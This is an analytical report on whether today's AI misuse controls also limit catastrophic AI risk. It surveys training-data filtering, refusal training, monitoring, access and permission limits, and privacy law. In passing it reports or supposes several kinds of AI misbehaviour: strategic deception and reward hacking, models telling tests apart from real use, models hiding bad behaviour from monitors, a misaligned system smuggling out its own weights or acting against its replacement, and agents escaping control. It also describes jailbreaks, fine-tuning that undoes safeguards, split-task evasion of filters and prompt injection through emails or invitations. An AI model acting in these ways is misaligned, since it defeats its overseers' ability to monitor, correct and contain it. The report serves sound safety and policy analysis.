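# Do controls on today's AI misuse also limit catastrophic AI in the future?

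## What misuse controls do and what limiting advanced AI would require

A misuse control is a rule or technical measure meant to stop people from using artificial intelligence (AI) to cause harm. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to explain how to make nerve gas and an identity check on customers who want a model with strong hacking skills. Companies run most of these controls, and governments add others through privacy law, limits on chip exports and record-keeping duties. Nearly all of them address the present worry that people will use AI for fraud, surveillance, hacking or weapons.

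Much more capable AI systems could do far greater harm than today's, and some of the catastrophes researchers fear don't require a malicious user. A control built against one kind of harm transfers if it also reduces another kind. Whether today's misuse controls transfer to catastrophes depends on what each control prevents, which varies widely.

### The main misuse controls

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, published in August 2026 by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes five safeguards that developers of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time) use. It covers safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and cyberattacks by non-state actors. Two change the model itself, two govern its use after release, and one informs the decision to release it.

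The earliest control is training-data filtering, in which the developer removes selected material, such as detailed weapons protocols, before training a model so that the model does not learn it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from an association of leading AI developers, describes the usual filtering tools, which are keyword lists and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories). It also describes several weaknesses. The same biology can help with a vaccine or a pathogen, so thorough filtering makes the model less useful to legitimate users. A model can sometimes combine harmless knowledge into a dangerous ability. Users can also restore the missing knowledge by pasting it into the conversation or training the model further.

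Later training, or post-training, shapes how the model responds. Developers show it examples of refusals or reward the answers that people prefer. The model keeps its underlying knowledge, so this safeguard is fragile. According to the Frontier Model Forum, training on a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo it, and a rephrased request (a "jailbreak") can get around it.

Monitoring begins once people are using the model. A misuse filter, often itself a language model, checks requests and answers and blocks or reroutes the dangerous ones. A variant called a linear probe needs less computation and checks the numbers the model computes internally rather than its text. When a filter flags something, the company can withhold the answer, end the session, pass the case to a human reviewer or, in severe cases, report it to the police. A patient attacker can still split a dangerous project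 into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts.

Access controls determine who can use which of a model's abilities. Under tiered access, a developer gives verified or selected users abilities that it withholds from the public. For example, vaccine researchers might get a version of the model that discusses pathogens more freely.

Before a model is released, testers measure whether it could, for example, substantially help someone build a biological weapon. This evaluation doesn't block misuse by itself. If the model crosses the threshold, the developer has to decide which other safeguards it needs and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an earlier GovAI overview for policymakers, Clifford judged none of the available methods wholly reliable, and developers generally combine several of them.

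### Three sources of catastrophe

In GovAI's inventory, the assumed culprit is an outsider who uses a model against its developer's wishes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates the danger with the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people in the Tokyo subway in 1995, hoping to bring about the end of the world. AI might give groups with this motive the skill they need. In 2022, researchers changed a system for designing medicines so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents.

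Officials, commanders or executives who already have legitimate access to AI can misuse it too. Hendrycks and colleagues count censorship and mass surveillance that lock in power among the catastrophic uses. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls powerful AI in the service of a malicious master the "bad principal problem" and proposes that governments keep such people away from large computing clusters. That remedy is little use when the malicious master is the government. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview of Transformative AI Misuse Risks* stresses that human choices could lead to catastrophe even if developers solved alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

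The remaining source is the AI system itself. Loss of control here means that a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop it. Definitions differ in how severe an incident must be. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) counts only cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, so that emergency planners concentrate on catastrophes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and notes that a chatbot bypassing one of its own guardrails would technically qualify. The definition used here falls between the two. It includes episodes that operators eventually ended, which are the only ones anyone can study.

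Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, break the risk into three parts: what a system can do, whether it tends to use those capabilities against human intentions, and the setting in which people deploy it. In February 2026 they judged that AI agents, systems that take actions through software tools over many steps, could not yet work alone for long enough to escape control. That judgment was dated by August, when *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cited two high-profile incidents from July, one reported by the UK's AI Security Institute and one involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

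The experimental evidence is patchier. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), found emerging support for strategic deception and for reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a task without doing what its designers wanted. Evidence on situational awareness, a model's ability to use facts about itself and its circumstances, was highly contested. The review rated the overall case as weak but attributed this to immature testing methods rather than to low risk.

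Different sources of harm need different defences, even if the damage might be the same. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, sorts risks by who the adversary is: the user in misuse, the AI in misalignment. Both definitions require harm that the developer did not intend, so neither covers a developer that itself gives the harmful order. People in authority therefore need a separate category. The sources can also combine. In one of the paper's examples, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out its own weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.

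### Limiting ability and limiting autonomy

A capability limit restricts what an AI system is able to do. For example, a translation program trained only on French and English cannot translate Japanese, no matter who uses it. An autonomy limit restricts what a system can do without human approval. For example, an email assistant may be able to draft replies but not send them until its user clicks a button.

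Many misuse controls do not limit what a model can do. An identity check restricts who can use a model but leaves it as capable as before, including inside the company that built it. Refusal training is a borderline case because it makes an ability harder to reach without removing it. The Frontier Model Forum accordingly lists it separately from methods that limit capability.

To limit the capability of advanced AI, governments would need control over several stages of a model's development and use. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) distinguishes restrictions on training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). Governments could restrict training through thresholds on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. But if a dangerous model already exists, training restrictions would come too late, and authorities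 would have to control who runs it and for what purpose.

Autonomy limits work mostly through permissions, which are enforced rules about which files, tools, accounts or networks a user or agent may reach. The Frontier Model Forum's examples include human approval before a model executes code, explicit consent before it opens sensitive data, and a time limit on unsupervised work. Such limits can contain the damage after other safeguards have failed. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends starting with them because operators can already decide where to deploy a system and what it can access, while nobody can yet say with confidence which capabilities and tendencies would lead to loss of control.

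*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) considers a rule that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance, and finds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. For example, a manager who approves two hundred requests a day with little review would still formally meet the approval requirement.

Shah and colleagues include monitoring and access control in their defences against both misuse and misalignment, but access control does a different job in each. It limits people's access to the model to prevent misuse, and limits the model's access to things in the world to guard against misalignment, on the principle that operators should treat an AI system like an employee they do not trust. Much of the security engineering is common to both, but a company could thoroughly control who uses its model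 and neglect to control what the model can access.

### The argument over present and future harms

Researchers disputed the link between present and future harms well before chatbots became common. By the late 2010s, one group was working on problems such as algorithmic bias and privacy, and another on far more advanced AI. Some in the first group thought work on advanced AI was a distraction, while some in the second thought it mattered far more than anything else.

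Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, attributed part of the disagreement to the terms "near-term" and "long-term", which combined four different things: capabilities (today's systems or much more advanced ones), impacts (soon or far in the future), certainty (well understood or speculative) and extremity (harm of any size or only the very large). Each is a spectrum, and an issue can be near-term in one sense and long-term in another. For example, today's data-intensive applications may be permanently changing privacy norms, which would be a long-term impact of present capabilities. Confusing these senses has affected the debate. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI with a survey showing that experts did not expect it soon, but Bostrom's argument did not depend on its coming soon.

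To prevent catastrophe, a misuse control would have to work on more advanced capabilities and against more extreme harm, which are two of these four dimensions. Who starts the harm often changes too. None of the four dimensions covers that change, and it may matter most.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) took a more political approach. It borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on a measure while still disagreeing about the reasons for it. Its model was the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute looks intractable. Stix and Maas saw room for them in setting norms for publishing AI research that could be misused, regulating military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting citizens from surveillance and manipulation.

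Stix and Maas acknowledge several drawbacks. An agreement of this kind may break down without warning, since nobody has worked out its limits. Reaching it early may cut off a conversation that would have produced a better policy. It may also settle on a vague principle, such as "responsible development", which commits nobody to anything. To avoid this, they suggest tying agreements to specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. The larger problem for this report's question is that two camps can both vote for a measure that works for only one of them. Stix and Maas offer a reason to form a coalition, but whether a given control would restrain a more capable system is a separate, technical question.

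In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) proposed a causal link between existing AI and existential catastrophe. A risk factor, a term they take from the philosopher Toby Ord, raises the chance of a catastrophe or weakens the response to it. Rivalry between states could lead developers to cut corners on safety. Surveillance could help a repressive regime make itself permanent. Recommendation algorithms that spread falsehoods could leave a population less able to act together in a pandemic. They presented these links as a hypothesis and estimated no probabilities. If they are right, some controls on present harms reduce catastrophic risk without limiting any AI system's capability or autonomy. For example, a ban on police face recognition would make permanent repression harder but would not restrain an AI agent that had escaped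 its operators.

The two camps have since moved closer, at least in their publications. Prunkl was a lead writer of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, Bucknall led a chapter, and Stix was in the writing group. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should cover every effort to reduce harm from AI, including work on bias and privacy, and judge each on its merits.

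The most direct claim of transfer appears in the Center for AI Safety's *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page document from the period when the European Union's AI Act was still a proposal. The center, which works on large-scale risks from AI, endorsed three measures that others had put forward for present harms:

- Legal liability for AI harms. Victims of misinformation or algorithmic bias could obtain redress. The claimed long-term benefit runs through incentives: a company that must pay for damage has reason to make safety a priority from the start.
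- Regulatory scrutiny of training data. This would combat bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. It might also prevent harm from goal misspecification, where developers train a system toward a goal that only approximates what they want, and the work of sourcing data responsibly would slow research on capabilities.
- Human oversight of automated systems. A person who can override a decision can correct a biased or false output. The same person, on this account, could detect and disable a hazardous system before it did harm.

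These mechanisms have little in common. Liability changes a developer's incentives. Scrutiny of data changes what goes into a model, and perhaps the pace of development. Only human oversight limits what a system does without approval. The document gives a plausible argument for each measure but no evidence that any of them would still work with a highly capable system.

### Four questions for any control

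Claims like these are too general to test as they stand. Four questions make them specific enough to check against a real control:

1. What does the control act on: the user, the model, the developer, an input or the target?
2. Does it still bind when the harmful act begins with the AI or with an authorised person?
3. Does it hold as capability grows?
4. Does it weaken another limit?

Where a control acts largely determines which sources of catastrophe it can limit. Know-your-customer checks, which require sellers of a risky service to establish who a customer is before the sale, act on the user. Data filtering acts on the model, and liability acts on the developer. Controls on chips or electricity act on the inputs to AI. Repairing a software flaw acts on the target of an attack, and it prevents criminals, soldiers and rogue agents alike from exploiting that flaw.

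Authorised people are hard to guard against because they can often change the controls themselves. *Position* (2026), a paper that warns AI researchers that they are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors, compares how hard it is to tamper with each layer of a model's controls. Changing the training data means retraining the model from scratch, which takes vast computing power and access to the whole production process. Changing the rules that apply while the model runs is easy for anyone with access to the running system. When the AI itself starts a harmful act without a harmful request, a filter that inspects customers' requests has nothing to detect.

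Growing capability can defeat a control in at least two ways. First, the system may get better at evading it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so an evaluation before release may miss a dangerous ability. Second, the people overseeing the system may fall behind. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between system and overseer widens, especially when the system works at machine speed. They plan to use AI to help with supervision, which may well be necessary but makes the control depend on the reliability of another AI system.

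Conflicts between limits are easy to miss because different teams or agencies are usually responsible for them. Detailed logs help investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but they also store private conversations that a privacy rule would require the company to delete. Techniques that keep weapons knowledge out of a model could also keep out political knowledge. Two safety measures can conflict as well. Shah and colleagues warn that if developers train a model to avoid setting off its monitor, the model may learn to hide its bad behaviour instead of stopping it, and the monitor would then no longer be useful as a warning.

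## Privacy law's data minimization rules

Data minimization is the legal principle that an organisation may collect, use and keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose. Legislators adopted it to protect people from surveillance, leaks and profiling, long before large language models existed. It could limit the huge collections of text that developers use to train models, since some of that text is about identifiable people, and a shortage of data might hold back what a model can do. It could also limit which of a user's files and accounts a finished agent may read as it works, and so limit what the agent can do without approval.

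### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. Its purpose-limitation rule requires organisations to collect this data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. Its minimization rule requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes. For example, a drug company studying prostate cancer asked France's data protection authority, the CNIL, for permission to process the records of all active patients at the participating medical centres. Most of them did not have prostate cancer, and the CNIL refused. CIPL (2025), an industry-funded privacy think tank, cites the case as one of disproportionate collection.

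The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, explained in December 2024 how the rules apply to AI models. The EDPB (2024) expects a developer to describe in some detail what type of model it is building, how the model should function, and whether it will sell the model or keep it for internal use. If a company claims that its finished model contains no personal data, regulators should check which data sources the company chose and excluded, and whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data before training.

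These rules do not cap the amount of data. CNIL's *AI and GDPR* says that a developer who cannot foresee every application may instead describe the type of system and its main functions. It adds that minimization does not prevent the use of large training datasets, although developers should generally select and clean the data. Indiscriminate web scraping is harder to defend because, as Mondaq's *Web scraping for AI training in France* explains, much of the personal data it collects is unlikely to be relevant.

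Data minimization is a poor limit on AI capabilities because the data a company may collect depends on its purpose, so the rule allows more data for more ambitious systems. A company building a French-to-English translator would struggle to justify collecting posts from medical forums, but one building a system to do almost any intellectual work can argue that almost any text is relevant.

### The EU's proposed changes

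In November 2025, the European Commission proposed looser rules in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its main clause on AI training, Article 88c, concerned the legal ground for using personal data. The GDPR lets an organisation process data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest", needs the data to pursue that interest, and does not override the interests or rights of the people concerned. AI developers often relied on this ground already, but lawyers disputed whether it covered training. Article 88c would have confirmed that it did, subject to safeguards. *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, from ztfr.eu, lists these as minimization, greater transparency and an unconditional right for individuals to object.

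Some experts doubted that the clause would change much. The EDPB and the EDPS, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, considered it unnecessary because regulators already accepted legitimate interest in some cases (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). Sens and Sievers (2026), in the *Zeitschrift für Datenschutzrecht*, concluded that it essentially confirmed existing law.

National governments at first explicitly rejected the clause in their compromise draft of 15 April 2026, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the governments, announced a negotiating position that restored the clause as Article 88bis (*Digital rulebook*, 2026).

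Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's text keeps the balancing test and the right to object. Its exception for sensitive data in training sets, such as health records, covers only data that developers gather unintentionally. Developers who find such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council also refused to narrow the definition of personal data. But it added an article on pseudonymised data, in which codes, for example, replace names. Such data would not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify the people behind it, so a developer that bought a dataset of this kind might not have to minimize it.

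The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls the Council's clause "digital expropriation". It argues that AI companies' commercial interests would typically override people's rights, and that the listed safeguards add nothing because they apply anyway. The balancing test would probably become easier for companies to pass if the statute named AI training as a legitimate interest, but they would still have to meet the minimization rule, which is a separate requirement.

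The changes are not yet law. Cornelißen expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament's political camps were still far apart in early October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

### The American permitted-purposes approach

Under the GDPR, a company chooses its purpose and then has to show that it needs the data. The American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan federal bill from 2024, would have limited companies to purposes set by law. A company could have used personal data only as necessary to provide a product or service the customer had requested, or for a purpose on a fixed list, such as protecting data security or meeting a legal obligation.

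Congress did not pass the bill. Maryland adopted a similar standard in 2024, allowing companies to collect only data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the product or service a consumer requests. CIPL lists sixteen other states with a weaker rule, under which the data must be necessary for the purposes the company has disclosed to the consumer.

Suppose a company that runs a recipe app wants to train a chatbot on the private messages its users send each other. In the sixteen states, it could add AI training to its privacy notice and argue that the training requires the messages. In Europe, it could claim a legitimate interest and make the same argument to a regulator. In Maryland, it would have a much harder time justifying the training, because its users asked for recipes and the app can supply them without training a chatbot.

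The federal bill would still have left most training text unrestricted, because its definition of personal data excluded publicly available information. It would have had more effect on private messages, voice recordings and other data that companies collect from their own customers.

### The claim that data law slows dangerous capability

Some people who worry about advanced AI hope that data law will delay it. This hope was part of the Center for AI Safety's case for scrutinising training data. In an informal version of the argument, even a few people refusing to let their data be used would slow developers down, because developers would have to find that data and keep it out or remove it later.

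Industry groups make a similar causal claim but regard the effect as a drawback. CIPL argues that strict limits on personal data "can conflict with what is required to build effective AI systems". It says developers often discover which data matter only during testing, so a rule that makes them decide in advance would exclude useful material. Developers of a hiring tool, for example, may need data on race and gender to correct bias. Early deletion can also prevent developers from repairing a faulty model or adding guardrails later.

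CIPL is part of the law firm Hunton, and its funders include the firm and more than 85 member companies, many of which would face higher costs under strict rules. Svenskt Näringsliv, a Swedish business federation with a similar interest, complained in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council's earlier retreat from the Commission's proposals was a step in entirely the wrong direction.

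People without that interest support some of the objections. Two German data protection authorities, for example, accept large datasets where developers need them to reduce bias. But CIPL's own survey of regulators also includes the European Data Protection Supervisor's view that more data does not automatically improve performance.

The hope of delay and the industry's complaint both rest on the premise that restrictions on data noticeably weaken models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2025) tested a related question by measuring how much performance a model loses if its developer honours website owners' requests that automated crawlers stay away. Owners make these requests in a file called robots.txt, and many have used it since mid-2023 to keep out AI companies.

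Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. They then trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models from scratch, one on the full collection and one on the reduced version, using 100 billion tokens, or fragments of words, for each. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the full-data model averaged 42.5% and the reduced-data model 42.8%, so the opt-outs made no measurable difference. They also trained a model without the pages of 1,158 news publishers, which removed about another 4% of the text. It averaged 42.6%.

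The reduced-data model did worse on facts from tables and lists, on false statements that people had written to fool language models, and on the contents of *New York Times* articles.

In another experiment, the researchers took a model trained only on permitted data and restored some of the blocked pages near the end of its training. News, mathematics and science pages had no consistent effect, but medical pages helped. In the longer version of the experiment, with 1.7 trillion tokens in total, the medical pages raised the score on a test drawn from biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of questions about public health and science from 44.5% to 46.9%.

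These results count against a large effect, but they come from very small models. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, both main models scored 32%, when guessing would give 25%. Tests on models this weak cannot show whether missing data would hold back advanced reasoning, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not properly test mathematics and science. Opt-outs also don't remove every copy of a text. The team still found *Times* passages in the reduced collection because other sites had republished them.

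The experiment also differs from a test of privacy law because website owners use robots.txt to express their own wishes, while minimization protects the people the data describe. A medical encyclopedia that blocks crawlers may contain almost no personal data, and an open family blog may contain a lot. The medical result is relevant to biological weapons because it suggests that losing specialist sources can weaken a model in that field. But those sources are mostly publishers' articles, which a company with enough money can license.

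### Skills that need little personal data

The abilities that would matter most in many catastrophes depend little on information about individuals. Mathematics is the clearest example. A model writes a proof in a formal language, a program checks every step, and if the proof passes, training strengthens whatever led the model to it. Code works in a similar way, because a developer can run a program and see whether it passes its tests. These automatic checks can score millions of attempts without anyone supplying the answers. In 2017, automatic scoring allowed DeepMind's AlphaZero to learn chess and Go at a superhuman level from the rules, without studying human games.

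Language models are usually trained first on human writing, including public code repositories that contain programmers' names and email addresses. A developer can delete these details and lose almost nothing useful, because a sorting algorithm works equally well whoever wrote it. A model's skill at hacking or AI research depends heavily on code and mathematics, so a strict minimization rule would barely slow the development of those skills.

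Developers who run short of training data can also use synthetic data, which is generated by a program. One model can write textbook explanations, worked problems or records of imaginary patients to train the next. The first model learned from human text, which may have included personal data, but it can produce more training material without anyone collecting new information about real people. According to CIPL, the European Data Protection Supervisor wants developers to use personal data only when alternatives such as synthetic data would not achieve the same goal. Minimization thus encourages developers to use a source of training data that doesn't run short.

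### AI Now's case: privacy and market power

Personal data matters much more for AI that targets particular people, for example by recognising their faces, guessing their moods or predicting which message will persuade them. The AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation critical of large technology companies, wants stricter data rules mainly because of these uses, and its argument does not depend on slowing AI in general.

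AI Now considers the GDPR's broad data minimization principle badly under-enforced. Nobody has settled, for example, whether maximising advertising revenue is a purpose that justifies almost unlimited data collection. In one exception, Sweden's regulator stopped a school from using face recognition to take attendance because it was disproportionate to the task. AI Now prefers "bright-line" rules that ban specific practices, such as targeted advertising or collecting workers' biometric data. A company cannot get around such a ban by describing its purpose more broadly.

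Its executive director, Kak, argued more broadly in 2023 testimony to Congress, *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, that privacy law already regulates AI. Italy used privacy law to suspend ChatGPT within months of its release, and lifted the ban after OpenAI gave users more information and let them keep their conversations out of training. American regulators fined Amazon for keeping children's data indefinitely and using it to improve its Alexa voice assistant.

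Kak also argued that only the largest technology companies have enough data and computing power to build large-scale AI, so limits on reusing customers' data would reduce an advantage that smaller rivals cannot match. noyb expects the Council's clause to benefit the companies that have spent decades collecting data. A rule that restricted new collection but let companies freely reuse the data they already held would protect those incumbents.

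Some of AI Now's reasoning does extend to catastrophic harm. A regime that wants to lock in its power through mass surveillance cannot analyse records that nobody kept. Deleting records therefore protects people even from officials who come to power later. Kak gives the example of Afghanistan, where the Taliban obtained biometric records held in American-managed databases. More capable AI would make old records more dangerous because it could search and combine them far more easily.

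The protection has a large gap, since governments can exempt themselves. The GDPR does not cover national security, and police work falls under a separate law. In the United States, a settlement permanently barred the face-recognition company Clearview AI from selling most private businesses access to its database, but did not restrict sales to police outside Illinois.

### Limiting what a running agent can see

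Minimization works better on agents than on training because an operator can decide exactly which data an agent can reach. But CIPL observes that agents often decide what data to process, which makes minimization particularly challenging. An operator can make that decision instead by setting permissions in software the agent doesn't control.

Take a scheduling assistant that a company provides to its staff. It needs to read their calendars to find times for meetings. The company decides that it does not need their email and leaves the mailboxes disconnected. If the permission holds, nobody can use the assistant to:

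- read login codes and password-reset links in order to take over an employee's other accounts;
- send confidential correspondence, such as contract terms or medical letters, to an outsider;
- search private messages for blackmail material;
- study how an employee writes to colleagues in order to impersonate that person;
- plant instructions in an incoming email for the assistant to follow.

This limit applies equally to a snooping manager, a hacker who has taken control of the assistant, and the assistant itself if it starts pursuing a goal of its own. The assistant also could not learn from staff email about a company plan to replace it, which a misaligned system might try to stop. Unlike a misuse filter, the limit works even if nobody has noticed anything wrong.

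An assistant with access only to the calendar can still cause harm. Calendar entries may show when someone's home is empty or which clinic they visit. An attacker can hide instructions in a meeting invitation as easily as in an email. If the assistant can create events, it can also send information out in an invitation, so permission to write needs a separate decision. The limit does not restrain the system's administrator, who can reconnect the mailboxes.

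The limit should hold fairly well as the assistant becomes more capable, because better reasoning alone does not give it access to a mailbox it lacks permission to open. The limit fails if the assistant can break the software that enforces the permission, which has been a practical concern since the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

Commercial pressure may weaken data minimization sooner. People often propose meetings by email, so a vendor could plausibly argue that an AI scheduler needs access to the user's inbox to work well. A broader purpose justifies more access, as it does with training data, and almost everything is relevant to an assistant that manages someone's whole working life.

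Data minimization law covers only personal data. An agent that can change a company's source code, spend its money or control its servers could do far more damage than one that reads email, but privacy law gives the company little reason to withhold those powers. Security engineers use a wider rule called least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access its task requires, whether or not personal data is involved. Least privilege would do more to prevent loss of control, although a company that has mapped its agents' access for privacy reasons has done part of the work needed to apply it.

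Some ways of minimizing data weaken other safeguards. CIPL's suggestions include running models on users' own devices and hiding part of a query from the provider. Both keep private conversations off company servers, where the provider's misuse filters would otherwise check them. A provider could build a filter into the on-device version, but a determined user could remove it. Deleting data early also conflicts with the need for detailed logs.

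## Removing hazardous material from training data

Training-data filtering removes text that could teach a model something dangerous, such as how to make a virus spread more easily. It differs from data minimization, which removes text because it describes people. Filtering is a capability limit, so the removed knowledge is unavailable to a customer, to a thief who steals the model, and to the model itself if it starts to pursue a goal of its own. Filtering protects more when a harmful act requires that particular knowledge and the model can't easily get it elsewhere.

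### How a developer filters a training set

The developer first chooses a subject to remove and decides how broadly to define it. Removing all of biology would take out most of medicine, but if the developer removes only instructions for building a weapon, the model could still piece a method together from ordinary virology papers. Most experiments choose a scope between these two and remove specialised research with both peaceful and hostile uses.

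Training sets contain hundreds of millions of documents, so developers have to screen them with software. A keyword search takes little compute and can rule out most documents as harmless. A classifier then estimates the probability that each remaining document is about the hazardous subject, and the developer removes every document that scores above a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text. Some developers replace the removed text with safe material on neighbouring subjects, so that the model still learns ordinary biology.

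After training, the developer tests the model on the hazardous subject and on everything else. The results mean little unless they are compared with those of a second model trained on the unfiltered text, so a careful experiment is expensive. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) credits work on pretraining data with building strong safeguards, but describes the experiments as expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

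### The Deep Ignorance experiments

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could make a model durably ignorant of biology relevant to weapons but otherwise normal. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

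The keyword list contained 6,178 technical terms that a separate language model had picked out of research papers. The filter flagged any document with two or more of these terms, which was about 8% of the main collection. In a trial, the list caught 98% of the target documents, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. A classifier could then review the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Even the most thorough version of this process added less than 1% to the training computation.

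The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-way multiple-choice questions about harmless facts closely related to weapons work. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, compared with about 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder format in which the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others.

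| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, harder format | MMLU (broad general exam) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| All suspect documents removed | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Classifier restored harmless documents in the last phase of training | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

In the harder format, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. They did somewhat better than guessing on multiple choice, which may partly reflect test-taking skill. Across four general tests, both filtered models averaged within two points of the unfiltered model, and the one whose training data had harmless documents restored scored slightly higher than the unfiltered model.

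O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a treatment after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The two methods performed about equally well on ordinary questions, but filtering withstood retraining better. The team retrained each model on two passes through 24,453 papers on the hazardous subject, which came to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens and took roughly 17 hours on two high-end chips. Filtering held up against more than ten times as much retraining as the earlier defences. Circuit breaking also failed quickly when the team retrained the models on Wikipedia text with no hostile purpose, while the filtered models still lacked the hazardous knowledge.

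The researchers acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not very many. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are fairly harmless. Making a dataset that taught real weapons skills might require experts who are hard to recruit.

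The team also tried to misinform models, rather than only keep them ignorant, by training them on false biology documents. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

All of these models were weak for their size even in 2025, and the questions measured recall of facts. Someone building a weapon also needs to plan experiments and work out why they fail, which a multiple-choice test does not measure.

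### Finer filters and larger models

Filtering would be of little use against catastrophe if it worked only on small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) examined how the effect of filtering changes with size, using models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford filtered out medicine, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while trying to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

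They also tried removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. A news report about the war in Syria, for instance, could lose its description of a parasitic disease and keep the rest. Removing tokens preserved more knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge.

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly reduced the models' knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

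The trend may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip past the filter. Labelling may also get harder. Their labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a company building the world's most capable model has no better model to label its data. When the researchers deliberately flipped some labels, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but the model then loses some of its other knowledge.

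Filtering could also have undermined refusal training, since a model trained without material on a subject might not distinguish dangerous questions about it from harmless ones. After refusal training, models trained on data with medical tokens removed declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. But models trained on data filtered by document were poor at distinguishing medical questions from ordinary requests.

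### What developers report

Most leading developers do some basic filtering of their training data for safety, according to Rathi and Radford, and GovAI listed such filtering among current safeguard practices in August 2026. O'Brien and colleagues found that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all mentioned filtering harmful content by 2025, but that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that developers vary widely in what they disclose about their safeguards.

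Some filtering has little to do with catastrophe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data before training. Detection tailored to individual harms is still only planned. Anthropic has gone further in research, writing in July 2026 that it had earlier filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data.

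Outsiders can test whether a commercial model answers dangerous questions, but if it doesn't, they usually cannot tell whether it lacks the information or is giving a refusal that someone could undo. The strongest published evidence therefore comes from small research models.

Companies also have a commercial reason to keep hazardous knowledge in their models, because vaccine researchers and hospital laboratories will pay for it. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. The developer could add the removed material back without retraining from scratch, since most of filtering's benefit comes early in training.

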